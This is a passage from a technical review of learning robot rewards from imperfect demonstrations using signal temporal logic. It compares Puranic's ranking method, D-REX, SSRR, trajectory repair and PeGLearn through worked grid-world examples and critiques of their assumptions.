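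For example, suppose one hypothesis counts a second of spare time as much as a meter of clearance, and another counts it a tenth as much. The score is the smaller weighted margin, so A and C score 0.2 and 1.5 under the first hypothesis, and 0.2 and 0.15 under the second. The probability that a person chooses C over A is then 79% under the first and 49% under the second. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, seeing that choice raises the probability of the first from 50% to 62%. One answer provides little information, and the method chooses each question for the information it is likely to yield.

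People in a driving simulator compared ways of approaching a pedestrian crossing and ways of overtaking. The learned formulas matched 94% of the answers used for training and 79% of those held back for validation, rising to 86% of the validation answers where the model was confident. This is fairly good evidence that weighted robustness can predict people's choices between safe drives. It is weaker evidence about demonstrations because, as Karagulle and colleagues note, surveys find that people usually want an automated car to drive differently from how they drive themselves.

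Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, used a related curve without treating it as a probability. Their loss for a pair is near 0 if the preferred drive has the higher score and near 1 if the order is wrong, with a steep logistic curve in between. Unlike the Bradley–Terry log-loss, which keeps growing as the scores of a wrongly ordered pair move further apart, this loss levels off, so a single odd answer can distort the fit less.

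Their paper also tested a baseline, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model whose score combined unweighted robustness with five frequency features of the drive. After training on one participant's choices between lawful drives at a stop sign, the baseline ranked the lawful drive higher in only 40% of pairs that contained a violation. Adding fifty such pairs to the training data raised this to 87%. The weighted-robustness method reached 100% in both cases. The baseline's errors came from its score, in which the other features could outweigh robustness, rather than from the Bradley–Terry formula. When weighted robustness is the only score in the formula, a drive that satisfies the rules always has a probability above one half of being preferred to one that breaks them.

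Other work on inferring formulas either does not model trajectory probabilities or does not use robustness margins. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) describes STL inference as a classification task, in which a formula is learned from signals labeled as desired or undesired. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues use likelihoods that depend only on whether a demonstration satisfies a linear temporal logic formula. There seems to be no published likelihood that includes STL robustness and is normalized over all trajectories. The nearest method normalizes over two trajectories at a time.

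### Thresholds and the normalizing constant

The constant matters most when the threshold is unknown. For "always at least $c$ meters away", the robustness is $D - c$, where $D$ is the closest approach, and so

$$e^{\beta(D-c)} = e^{-\beta c}\,e^{\beta D}.$$

The factor $e^{-\beta c}$ is the same for every trajectory. An unnormalized score keeps this factor and rises as the threshold $c$ falls, so maximizing the score always selects the loosest threshold available. In the normalized likelihood, the factor also appears in every term of $Z$ and cancels, so the likelihood doesn't depend on $c$.

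The table shows the results for A, B and C in the 5 m hall with β = 1. The bounded column uses a margin that stays between −1 m and 1 m. In the last column, the probability is divided equally among all paths that satisfy the requirement, whatever their margins.

| Threshold | Unnormalized | Normalized | Normalized, bounded | Satisfaction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1,339 | 0.0004 | 0.0101 | 0.0080 |
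| 0.2 m | 735 | 0.0004 | 0.0110 | 0.0090 |
| 1 m | 67 | 0.0004 | 0.0078 | 0.0156 |
| 1.2 m | 37 | 0.0004 | 0.0060 | 0.0182 |
| 2 m | 3.3 | 0.0004 | 0.0023 | 0 |

The normalized likelihood doesn't rule out 2 m, a limit that A broke, because a violation only lowers the score and the model has no cutoff at zero. By contrast, the satisfaction-only likelihood favors strict limits and is highest at 1.2 m, the strictest limit that everyone met. This preference comes from its normalization, which spreads the same total probability over fewer paths when the requirement is strict. Shah and colleagues found that a version of their likelihood without any such correction favored simple, uninformative formulas, much as the unnormalized score favors loose thresholds.

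Comparisons can't determine the threshold either. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model depends only on score differences, so the scores need an extra constraint, such as an average of zero, to have definite values. But zero robustness already marks the boundary between satisfying and violating the specification, and setting the average to zero for convenience loses that boundary.

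Bounding the score makes the thresholds distinguishable because the flat part moves with $c$. The likelihood then peaks at 0.2 m. At that threshold, the score reaches its maximum at a distance of 1.2 m, exactly A's closest approach, so all three people get the full score and as few other paths as possible share it. The data therefore determine the distance beyond which more clearance brings no benefit. The threshold is that distance minus the width of the ramp, so it depends on the 1 m width that the designer chose.

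Joining requirements with "and" also prevents the cancellation. With the deadline included, the score is the smaller of $D - c$ and $20 - \tau$, so changing $c$ affects only trajectories whose clearance margin is the smaller. As $c$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2 m, B's score falls from 2 to 1 to 0, while C's stays at 1.5, set by the time margin. The Bradley–Terry probability of choosing C over B rises from 38% to 62% to 82%, so choosing C is evidence for a stricter clearance limit.

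That evidence depends on how meters are weighed against seconds. With clearance in feet and β still equal to 1, the probability at the 1 m limit would be 14% instead of 62%. So the threshold partly reflects how much a person values clearance, and a learner could easily mistake that preference for a stricter rule. Every formula without negation also has an ambiguity. Raising the clearance limit by one meter and cutting the deadline by one second lowers every score by exactly one, which leaves the normalized likelihood unchanged.

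### A separate β for each demonstrator

Using the same β for everyone assumes that they are all equally reliable. This assumption is a known weakness of preference models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects (differences between the people who give the answers) among the Bradley–Terry assumptions that real data often violate. The natural extension gives each person $k$ their own coefficient $\beta_k$ and keeps the same formula φ for everyone.

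With one recording per person, this adds no information. In the 5 m hall, the best-fitting values are −0.76 for A, −0.25 for B and 0.96 for C, which are just their closest approaches on another scale. A learner that treated these values as measures of skill would infer that A was trying to get close to the obstacle.

More recordings improve the estimate of $\beta_k$ only slowly, because its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{Var}(\rho)}$ for $n$ independent recordings. In the 5 m hall, the variance is about 2.1 m² for a near-random demonstrator, so ten recordings give a standard error of 0.22, and it takes about 30 to tell $\beta_k = 0.25$ from pure chance. The formula must also be right, because a person who very precisely pursues a different goal will look careless when scored with the wrong formula.

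Repeated questions measure a person's consistency more directly. Karagulle and colleagues showed participants the same fifty pairs of stop-sign drives twice to see how decisive they were, and every method they tested was worse at predicting the choices of less consistent participants. Under Bradley–Terry, a person who chooses the better drive with probability $p$ gives the same answer twice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and all the pairs are about equally hard, $p$ is 89%, so β times the difference in score is about 2.1. The experimenter can separate steady preferences from guesswork this way without knowing which drive is better, but finding β itself also requires the scale of the score. The closest equivalent for demonstrations is to have each person perform the same task several times from the same starting position. The spread between runs shows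 how consistent the person is, though a steady habit of swinging wide would look just as consistent as a deliberate choice.

### Computing the constant

On a small grid, $Z$ is easy to compute. Nine moves in four directions make 262,144 action sequences, and a computer can score all of them. A hundred moves make about $10^{60}$. With ordinary rewards, a program doesn't have to score every sequence. The rewards add up over time, so the exponential of their total splits into one factor per step, and the program can build up $Z$ step by step. The exponential of a minimum over the whole path doesn't split in this way.

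For "always", the program only needs to track the lowest value so far and the robot's position. On a six-by-six grid, the distance to the nearest forbidden cell, counted in moves, takes at most eleven values, so there are at most 396 combinations of position and lowest value at each step. Nested formulas need more memory. For example, if a signal must settle within 600 time units and stay settled for 300, the program must track how long and how well the signal has been settled.

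In continuous spaces, the usual method is to estimate the integral from random samples. This works well when a path has a single free number. In the 5 m hall, a hundred random values of the closest approach give $Z$ to within about 12% with β = 1 and about 34% with β = 5. The method fails for whole trajectories. If each of 100 distance readings varies independently between 0 and 5 m, only about one random path in five billion stays at least 1 m away throughout, so a sample of any practical size would miss the paths that contribute most to $Z$ when β is large. Each new formula or value of β also needs its own estimate, although the same samples can sometimes be reused with new weights.

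Importance sampling improves on this by drawing paths from promising regions, such as the neighborhood of the demonstrations or the output of a planner, and dividing each path's contribution by its chance of selection. The samples can still miss an entire region, such as all the routes around the other side of the obstacle. The estimate of $Z$ is then usually too low, and the error is largest for formulas that give high scores to many undemonstrated paths. Those formulas look better than they should, so a poor estimate of $Z$ can bring back some of the unnormalized score's bias toward loose requirements.

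## Ranking demonstrations and discounting the faulty ones

Puranic and colleagues' method doesn't need the normalizing constant, because it never assigns a probability to a trajectory. It scores the demonstrations, ranks them by score, and converts the result into a reward for each place the robot visited. They presented the original version, for deterministic environments with finitely many states, at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning. Puranic's doctoral thesis, *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations* (2024), gives a fuller account.

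The method assumes that at least one demonstration meets every requirement, that the robot can observe its complete state, and that the requirements match the task. Puranic notes that if the requirements don't match the task, the robot will learn to satisfy the formulas instead of doing what the user had in mind.

### Weights from a dependency graph

The user first draws a graph with one node for each requirement. An arrow from clearance to arrival, for example, means that clearance takes priority over arrival. The arrows may not form a cycle, and every hard requirement typically has a path to every soft one. The ancestors of a requirement are all the requirements from which a chain of arrows leads to it, and its weight is

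$$w(\varphi) = |\Phi| - |\mathrm{ancestors}(\varphi)|,$$

where $|\Phi|$ is the total number of requirements. In the grid-world experiments, avoiding obstacles has no ancestors, reaching the goal depends on avoiding obstacles, and reaching it quickly depends on both. Their weights are therefore 3, 2 and 1. The softmax turns these into shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Puranic also allows plain linear scaling, which would give 50%, 33% and 17%.

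Because the weights count ancestors, the shares depend on how many requirements the user writes down as well as how much each one matters. If the user adds a second hard requirement, such as staying inside the workspace, and makes both soft requirements depend on it, the weights become 4, 4, 2 and 1. The share for reaching the goal then drops from 24% to 6%, although the user cares about the goal as much as before. Splitting one safety rule into two formulas has the same effect.

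Puranic suggests surveys or questionnaires as a source for the graph. A later version of the method infers the priorities from the demonstrations instead.

### Scoring three demonstrations

A grid version of the running example shows how the scores work. The robot starts at the left end of the bottom row, which is five cells wide. The goal is at the right end, and an obstacle is in the cell halfway between them. A climbs one row, passes directly above the obstacle and reaches the goal in six moves. C climbs two rows and needs eight moves. D, a new demonstrator, drives straight through the obstacle and reaches the goal in four.

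The robot must always stay at least one cell from the obstacle, must eventually reach the goal, and should arrive within ten moves. Distances count horizontal and vertical moves. Dividing the time margin by ten keeps all the margins between −1 and 1. Weighting the margins by the softmax shares and adding them up gives the scores:

| Demonstrator | Clearance (67%) | Goal (24%) | Time (9%) | Score | Rank |
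|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 3 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.37 | 1 |

A's clearance margin is zero, which the method counts as satisfied. A took the shortest safe route, yet C's score is more than three times as high. The user gave clearance the highest priority because collisions are unacceptable, but the weighted sum applies the same high weight to clearance beyond the requirement. If the clearance margin stopped counting once the requirement was met, A would score 0.28 and C 0.26, and A would rank first.

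### From scores to rewards

The method next assigns a reward to individual states. In a good demonstration, one that meets every requirement, the reward rises along the path. For the state at position $l$ out of $L$, it is

$$r(s_l) = \frac{l}{L}\, r_\xi,$$

where $r_\xi$ is the demonstration's score. The start of the path gets a small fraction of the score and the final state gets all of it, which draws the robot toward the goal.

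A bad demonstration is one that violates a hard requirement. Its violating states get the reward $r_\xi$, which should be negative, and all its other states get zero. Puranic does not penalize the other states because they may also belong to a good demonstration or to the policy that the robot eventually learns.

For D, the obstacle cell therefore gets −0.37 and the other four cells get nothing. The method neither copies D's run nor penalizes all of it, but it also learns nothing from the parts that D did well. A long, skillful demonstration with one brief violation contributes only a warning about where the violation happened, which the robot could have worked out from the formula and a map alone.

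The penalty depends on the rest of the run. D's violation alone would carry a penalty of 0.67, but D also gets credit for reaching the goal quickly, which nearly halves the penalty. A run that hit the same obstacle and never reached the goal would put a larger penalty on the same cell.

With smaller violations, the penalty can become a reward. Puranic states that a bad demonstration has a negative total, but the weighted sum doesn't guarantee this. If D had only grazed the obstacle, with a clearance margin of −0.3, the score would have been +0.10, and the robot would have received a reward for the violation. This can happen whenever the violation is smaller than about half the full scale and the other margins are large. On the grid, every collision has a margin of −1, so the problem appears only in continuous spaces or with other scales.

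The two definitions also do not cover every run. A run that avoids all obstacles but stops before the goal is neither good, since it misses a soft requirement, nor bad, since it breaks no hard one. Several experiments included such incomplete demonstrations, but the definitions contain no rule for rewarding them.

### The rank multiplier and the worst demonstration

To combine the demonstrations, the method multiplies each one's rewards by its rank, adds them up cell by cell, and normalizes the result:

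$$R(s) \propto \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{rank}(\xi_j)\, R_{\xi_j}(s).$$

Puranic explains that higher-ranked demonstrations should count for more, so the best of $m$ demonstrations must have rank $m$ and the worst must have rank 1. The totals before normalization are:

| Cell | A × 2 | C × 3 | D × 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.39 |
| one cell above the obstacle | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
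| two cells above the obstacle | 0 | 1.55 | 0 | 1.55 |
| obstacle | 0 | 0 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| goal | 0.56 | 2.78 | 0 | 3.35 |

C's route gets by far the most reward. C already had the highest score, and the rank multiplies that advantage again.

The multiplier has the opposite effect on penalties. D's recording is the worst, so its penalty gets the smallest multiplier, and the obstacle ends up with a penalty only 11% as large as the goal's reward. Adding good demonstrations makes the imbalance worse. With ten recordings like C's and one like D's, the penalty would be about 0.6% of the goal's reward.

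The ranks can also give a less serious violation the larger penalty. Suppose a fourth person, E, collides with a different obstacle and scores −0.5. E takes rank 1 and D moves up to rank 2, so E's obstacle gets −0.50 and D's gets −0.73, even though D's violation was less serious. Reversing the ranks would strengthen the penalties but give the best demonstration the least influence. A more sensible fix would apply the ranks only to good demonstrations and give bad ones a separate multiplier that grows with the violation.

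Besides these penalties, the method checks the hard requirements during its last stage, reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries out actions and gradually learns which ones lead to the most reward. For deterministic grids, the method uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. At every step, Puranic's version computes the robustness of the run so far for each hard requirement and adds the sum to the reward. It also ends the run as soon as the robot violates a hard requirement. Puranic says the added robustness compensates for cases where a bad demonstration outranks a good one.

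The check during training therefore probably improves safety more than the bad demonstrations do. It applies to every obstacle on the map, while D's recording leads to a penalty for only one.

Taken literally, a reward for each visit to a state would also teach the robot to stay near the goal without entering it. In the example, ten moves back and forth between the two cells above the goal would earn about 26 in total, while entering the goal earns 3.35 and ends the run. The trained robots did reach their goals, so the programs may have avoided this problem, perhaps through normalization or limits on the length of a run. Potential-based reward shaping, a standard remedy, rewards the robot for the change in value from one state to the next, so moving back and forth brings no gain.

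### What the first experiments compared

The main comparison was with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MCE-IRL), a version of the maximum entropy approach for environments where actions can have random outcomes. It assumes that the demonstrations are close to optimal. Puranic lists the number of demonstrations that each method used and the average time it took to infer a reward:

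| Task | Demonstrations, STL method | Demonstrations, MCE-IRL | Seconds, STL method | Seconds, MCE-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 grid | 3 | 70 | 2.62 | 3.77 |
| 7×7 grid | 5 | 150 | 2.74 | 6.81 |
| FrozenLake 4×4 | 4 | 150 | 2.81 | 3.96 |
| FrozenLake 8×8 | 5 | 800 | 3.11 | 13.18 |
| Mountain Car | 2–3 | 10–20 | 2.95 | over 60 |

FrozenLake is a game in which the player crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to reach a flag on a hill.

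On the 5×5 grid, the STL method used two good demonstrations and one bad one, while MCE-IRL used 70 nearly optimal ones. The STL method's reward still looked more like the true reward, which the experimenters had defined. On a 7×7 grid with two goals, MCE-IRL failed to recover a suitable reward from 300 demonstrations. For this task, the STL method trains a policy for each possible order of the goals, subject to the hard requirements, and picks the policy with the highest total robustness on the soft requirements. With two suboptimal demonstrations, it found a short, safe route to both goals.

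These differences are large, but only the STL method received the requirements. Its formulas identified the goal and ruled out the obstacles, and the program kept checking the hard requirements during training. MCE-IRL had to infer all of this from the demonstrations. The comparison shows that a few formulas can replace many demonstrations, but not that ranking makes better use of imperfect demonstrations. An experimenter could test the ranking itself by training a robot with the same formulas and no demonstrations, or with the same demonstrations in random order. Puranic also compares the method with Q-learning on hand-written rewards. The STL method needed less exploration, but those rewards contain less information than the formulas.

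The demonstrations were also few, and some didn't come from people. On the 5×5 grid without randomness, one user provided two demonstrations by clicking on cells. For the 4×4 version of FrozenLake, Q-learning programs with different settings produced all four demonstrations. Q-learning also produced the two Mountain Car demonstrations. Both were optimal and the task had a single requirement, so it tested neither the treatment of imperfect demonstrations nor the dependency graph.

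The 8×8 version of FrozenLake tested transfer. The robot used the reward from one map to learn to cross three others with holes in different places. However, the goal stayed in the same place, and the program could check the safety formula against the new holes.

The speed requirement may have had no effect on the ranking. Its formula uses "eventually" instead of "always", so if read literally, it gives every demonstration on a map the same margin. The time limit was the length of the shortest path to the goal, so under the intended reading, only the shortest paths would satisfy the requirement and most safe demonstrations would not count as good.

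The experimenters also didn't vary the amount of noise in the demonstrations, so the results don't show how many noisy recordings the ranking can tolerate or whether a sensor error could make a good demonstration score badly. The effect of noise on minimum scores suggests that it could.

### Random outcomes and continuous motion

*Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) extends the method to robots whose actions sometimes fail and to continuous states. It keeps the scores, the graph and the ranks the same but changes the rewards for states.

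Suppose the robot slips with probability $p$ at each move and goes in one of the other directions instead. The chance of following a path with $L$ states exactly is then $(1-p)^{L-1}$. The extension divides the demonstration's score by this chance:

$$\hat r_\xi = \frac{r_\xi}{(1-p)^{L-1}}.$$

The aim is to draw the robot back to the demonstrated path more strongly when that path is harder to follow. Each state on a good path gets $(1-p)\,\frac{l}{L}\,\hat r_\xi$. States the robot could have reached by slipping get a share of this value equal to the probability of that slip. Penalties from bad demonstrations grow and spread in the same way.

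The division favors long demonstrations. With a 20% chance of slipping, it multiplies D's score by 2.4, A's by 3.8 and C's by 6.0. C's score rises from 3.3 to 5.2 times A's only because C's detour took two more moves. For a path with 100 states, the multiplier would be nearly four billion. Puranic mentions normalizing and capping the rewards for computation and display.

Spreading the reward can also make a forbidden state attractive. A passes directly above the obstacle, and a slip there would take the robot into it, so A's demonstration adds a small positive reward to the obstacle cell. In the example, D's penalty outweighs this reward, but without D the obstacle would have a positive reward. Puranic acknowledges that the method can make this mistake and again relies on the check during training to correct it.

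On a 5×5 grid with a 20% chance of slipping, one user gave four demonstrations, and the trained robot reached the goal in about 81% of 100 trials. The robot must have learned to recover from slips, because one that replayed an eight-move path would finish without slipping only 17% of the time. The 81% is hard to judge without knowing the best achievable rate. MCE-IRL, again without the formulas, needed about 300 demonstrations on this grid and more than 1,000 on the 8×8 FrozenLake.

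The method also requires knowing how often the robot slips. Puranic suggests asking the user after each part of a demonstration whether it went as intended, or having a robot replay the demonstration and counting how often it strays.

In continuous spaces, two demonstrations almost never contain exactly the same state, so adding rewards state by state no longer works. The extension centers a Gaussian distribution on each recorded state and draws random samples around it, giving smaller rewards to samples farther from the center. A neural network then learns to predict the reward for any state, including states that don't appear in the demonstrations.

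Puranic tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a goal, stay on the drivable surface and keep 3 units away from hazards. Of the eight demonstrations, one went through a pothole and one left the road. He counts the other six as good, but four of the eight were slow to arrive, so at least two of the good ones were slow. "Good" therefore seems to mean only that a demonstration breaks no hard requirement.

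The network's predicted rewards matched the positions of the goal, the hazards and the boundaries. This is weak evidence, because the network's inputs included a label marking each position as hazard, goal, drivable area or off the map. It could have predicted most of the pattern from the labels alone. Puranic also varied the width of the Gaussian distributions and the number of samples to see how they affected the reward. Widening the distributions spreads a reward over a larger area, but it does not test noisier driving. For this task, he reports reward maps but no success rate for a trained car.

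### Ranking by added noise

Ranking is also possible without a temporal logic formula. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that creates worse demonstrations on purpose. D-REX first trains a policy to copy the original demonstrations by behavior cloning. It then runs this policy with a growing share of its actions replaced by random ones, and ranks the noisier runs lower. A neural network learns a reward that reproduces the ranking, using the Bradley–Terry model with total learned reward in place of robustness. Finally, the robot learns to maximize that reward.

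Features that become more common as noise increases are probably bad, and those that become rarer are probably good. The learner can ignore features that are equally common at every noise level. Brown and colleagues also prove that comparisons quickly narrow down the possible rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, about seven random comparisons would eliminate 99% of the ambiguity. In practice, random comparisons based on the true reward are not available, so D-REX uses noise as a substitute. On simulated robots and Atari games, it could perform much better than the demonstrators.

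D-REX needs neither specified requirements nor human rankings, but it does need demonstrations that are better than random behavior and an environment where it can safely run bad policies. How it treats a violation depends on how often the violation occurs in the demonstrations. The cloned policy will probably not cross an obstacle if only one of many demonstrations does, but it will if they all do.

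Suppose D-REX had only D's demonstration. The clone without added noise would hit the obstacle every time. With half of its actions random, it would leave the bottom row before reaching the obstacle in about a third of its runs. D-REX would rank these noisier runs lower, although some of them would be safer, and crossing the obstacle would look like a feature of good driving. With a formula, the robot could recognize the violation however often people repeated it.

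In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) object that a ranking ignores how much better one demonstration is than another. They prove that with three noise levels, the D-REX loss puts the middle run's reward halfway between the other two. A run with 1% noise and a run with 50% noise would therefore get the same reward if each were compared with runs at 0% and 100%. When they added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated control tasks, performance followed an S-shaped curve instead. A fitted sigmoid explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under the D-REX assumption.

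Their method, SSRR, uses this curve. It first uses inverse reinforcement learning to produce a rough reward and a policy, then runs the policy with different amounts of noise and scores the runs with the rough reward. It fits a sigmoid to the scores and trains a new reward to match the sigmoid. On three simulated robots, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work. The resulting policies improved on the demonstrations by 141–192%, versus 39–89% for D-REX. In a real table tennis task, the robot returned the ball 32% faster and with 40% more topspin than in the user's demonstrations.

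SSRR needs the same kind of information as D-REX and has the same difficulty with violations that demonstrators repeat. It learns its rough reward from the demonstrations, so a habit that all the demonstrators share will look desirable from the start. The sigmoid describes how performance declines with noise, but it can't show whether the original behavior broke a rule.

Later work questioned the use of noise to make a policy worse. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that random actions may do much or little damage, depending on whether they occur at a critical moment. Noise also reproduces only some of the ways people perform badly. They replaced it with more systematic ways of degrading a policy, and the learned rewards correlated with the true ones at least as well as those of a leading earlier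 method. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also objects that, in more complex tasks, performance may not decline steadily as noise increases. Its method uses demonstrations from people of different abilities and infers their levels of expertise from the data.

Puranic objects that SSRR has to generate additional trajectories and does not address safety. Both objections are fair, but SSRR also works for tasks that nobody can describe with a formula. For example, a user may find it much easier to show a good topspin stroke than to write down what makes it good.

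### Repairing a faulty demonstration

Another option is to change the faulty part of a demonstration and keep the rest. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, let a user demonstrate a movement and then add requirements in linear temporal logic, such as not tipping a cup until it is close to the bowl. A neural network learns a new movement by minimizing

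$$\text{distance from the demonstration} + \eta \times \text{violation},$$

where the constant η sets how much the requirement counts. Both terms are differentiable, so the network can learn by gradient descent. It needs the recorded movement, the positions of the relevant objects and the formula.

For a demonstration with one violation, this usually means a local correction, because every other change increases the distance from the original. However, a small η can leave part of the violation in place. The violation term uses rules similar to STL robustness, but it is zero whenever the requirement holds, apart from small smoothing errors, so a demonstration that exceeds the requirement by a wide margin has no advantage over one that just meets it.

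In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026) turn the requirement into a strict constraint. They write the task as a temporal behavior tree, which combines STL formulas into larger plans. A tree can require subtasks in sequence, require at least a certain number of them (such as any two of three goals), or accept any one of several alternatives.

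The repair program leaves a demonstration unchanged if it satisfies the tree. Otherwise, it looks for the trajectory that satisfies the tree, obeys a simplified model of the robot's motion, and has the smallest total distance from the original at corresponding moments. Finding the exact optimum can take too long, because the program must choose which alternatives to satisfy and when. Where possible, it picks the options with the highest robustness in advance, which leaves an easier optimization problem. If that fails, it tries other choices until it runs out of time.

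The repaired trajectory must have the same length as the original. D reached the goal in four moves, but the shortest safe route takes six, so D cannot be repaired. A repair would be possible if D's recording went on for two more time steps while the robot waited at the goal. In the repaired trajectory, the robot would move right once, go up one row, pass directly above the obstacle and come down to the goal. This keeps D's first move and changes the rest as little as possible.

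The repaired path has a clearance margin of zero because the smallest change that moves a path out of a forbidden region usually stops at the edge. Ranking by robustness favors C's wide detour, while repair tends to produce paths that only just meet the requirement. These paths stay closer to the original demonstration but leave less room for error if the robot's sensors or the motion model are inaccurate.

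The repaired and unchanged demonstrations then guide reinforcement learning. Each position has a value that is highest on the demonstrated paths and falls with distance from them, and the robot receives a penalty for moving beyond a set distance. The learning algorithm bases a reward on changes in this value, which is the potential-based shaping mentioned earlier, so the guidance does not change which policies are optimal. All the paths count equally, whatever their margins. A separate reward, based on the robustness of the tree, measures progress on the task.

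Puranic and colleagues tested the method on a 10×10 grid and on simulated mobile robots. Trained programs provided the 50 demonstrations in each test. The grid demonstrations came from different stages of training, so the early ones were poor. The mobile robot demonstrations came from a program trained without a penalty for collisions. Each repair took less than one second on the grid and less than three seconds for the mobile robots.

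On the grid, the robot learned faster with the repair method than with only a sparse reward. With a single mobile robot, the repair method and an expert-designed reward both achieved a 100% success rate, with similar costs for touching obstacles. With two robots, both again reached 100%, but the repair method's cost rate was 47% lower. None of these comparisons used the same demonstrations without repair, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the repair rather than the added guidance.

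Unlike the other methods, repair needs an approximate model of the robot's motion as well as the formulas. The model doesn't have to match the robot exactly; in the experiments, a model of a forward-only car worked for robots with other kinds of steering. The guidance became less precise when the obstacles moved between runs, because a position that was safe in one layout could be inside an obstacle in another.

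## Inferring priorities from margins with performance graphs

The ranking method requires the user to arrange the requirements by priority in a graph. That is manageable with three requirements, but six can be ordered in 4,683 ways, counting ties. In *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022) replace the user's graph with a performance graph, which their algorithm, PeGLearn (Performance-Graph Learning), infers from the demonstrations. The graph still has one node per requirement, but its arrows run from requirements that the demonstrators met by a larger margin to those they met by a smaller one.

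### From margins to a graph

PeGLearn scales the margins with tanh, then builds a graph for each demonstration by comparing every pair of requirements. If two margins differ by at least a small threshold ε, it draws an arrow from the larger to the smaller, labeled with the difference. Smaller differences get no arrow, so margins of 1.00 and 0.99 count as a tie.

To combine the graphs, PeGLearn averages the label of each arrow over all demonstrations, counting a missing arrow as zero. If demonstrators differed, arrows may run in both directions between two requirements. PeGLearn then subtracts the smaller label from the larger and keeps the remaining arrow if its label is at least ε. The graph can't contain longer loops either, because the differences around a loop add up to zero within each demonstration and ε removes only small differences. The ancestor counts and the softmax from the ranking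 method then turn this graph into shares.

The grid example from the ranking method shows the effect. A passed right next to the obstacle, C made a wide detour and D drove through it. Their margins already lie between −1 and 1, so the table uses them directly, with ε = 0.05:

| | Goal → time | Goal → clearance | Time → clearance | Clearance → time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | – |
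| C | 0.8 | – | – | 0.8 |
| D | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | – |
| average | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| after subtraction | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | – |

Reaching the goal gets 67% of the weight, time 24% and clearance 9%. Clearance, which had the largest share in the user's graph, now has the smallest.

Clearance ranks last because of D. Without D, its average margin would be 0.5, and it would rank above the time requirement, at 0.3. When a demonstrator violates a requirement, the negative margin lowers that requirement's average, so the learner gives it a lower priority.

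The new weights also change D's score from −0.37 to +0.72, close to A's 0.76 and C's 0.80. Because the weights multiply margins in a sum, rather than inside a minimum as in weighted STL, reaching the goal can outweigh the collision. The ranking method gives a violating state the score of the whole demonstration, so it would assign the obstacle cell a positive reward. Only the separate check of hard requirements during training would keep the robot away from that cell.

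Apart from the effect of ε, these steps amount to ranking the requirements by their average margin. In the example, the averages are 1 for the goal, 0.4 for time and 0 for clearance, and their differences are the labels in the last row. Counting ancestors then discards the size of these differences, so averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 would give the same shares of 67%, 24% and 9%.

Averaging can also hide disagreement between demonstrators. If half of them favor clearance and the other half favor time by the same amount, the arrows cancel and both requirements get equal weight, even though no demonstrator gave them equal priority.

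Puranic and colleagues prove that if one demonstration has margins at least as large as another's on every requirement, PeGLearn gives it a total score at least as high. The proof requires only that the weights are nonnegative, so it does not show whether the inferred priorities are correct. The result would also hold for random nonnegative weights or for the correct weights in reverse order.

### A requirement that is easy to exceed

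PeGLearn assumes that demonstrations accurately reflect what the demonstrators intended. Because the graph contains only margins, this amounts to assuming that they cared more about the requirements they met by wider margins. A simple way to test this is to include a requirement that everyone exceeds without trying.

Suppose that in the original example, with distances in meters and times in seconds, the robot must also finish with at least 10% of its battery charge. A, B and C all finish with 90%. Dividing the margins by ranges of 10 m, 40 s and 100% gives averages of 0.14 for clearance, 0.13 for time and 0.80 for the battery. With ε = 0.04, the shares are:

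| Battery limit | Battery | Clearance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 85% | 6% | 47% | 47% |

With a limit of 10%, PeGLearn gives the battery more weight than the other two requirements combined, although the three people may not have thought about the battery. Raising the limit to 85% cuts the battery's share of the weight to 6%. A user who sets a stricter limit probably cares more about the battery, but PeGLearn gives it less weight for the same three drives.

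The demonstrators gave up nothing for the battery margin, but C gave up time for extra clearance, which is at least some reason to think C valued the clearance. PeGLearn does not distinguish between a margin that required a tradeoff and one that did not.

The published experiments contain requirements of the free kind. In a test with a simulated industrial robot, two of the formulas keep its speed and turning rate within limits that match what the robot can do, so a demonstrator could hardly break them. A driving test, described below, has three requirements with very different ceilings:

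| Requirement | Largest possible margin | After tanh |
|---|---|---|
| stay within 0.3 m of the lane center | 0.3 m | 0.29 |
| drive at 0 to 65 mph | 14.5 m/s | 1.00 |
| no vehicle less than 15 m ahead | 0 | 0 |

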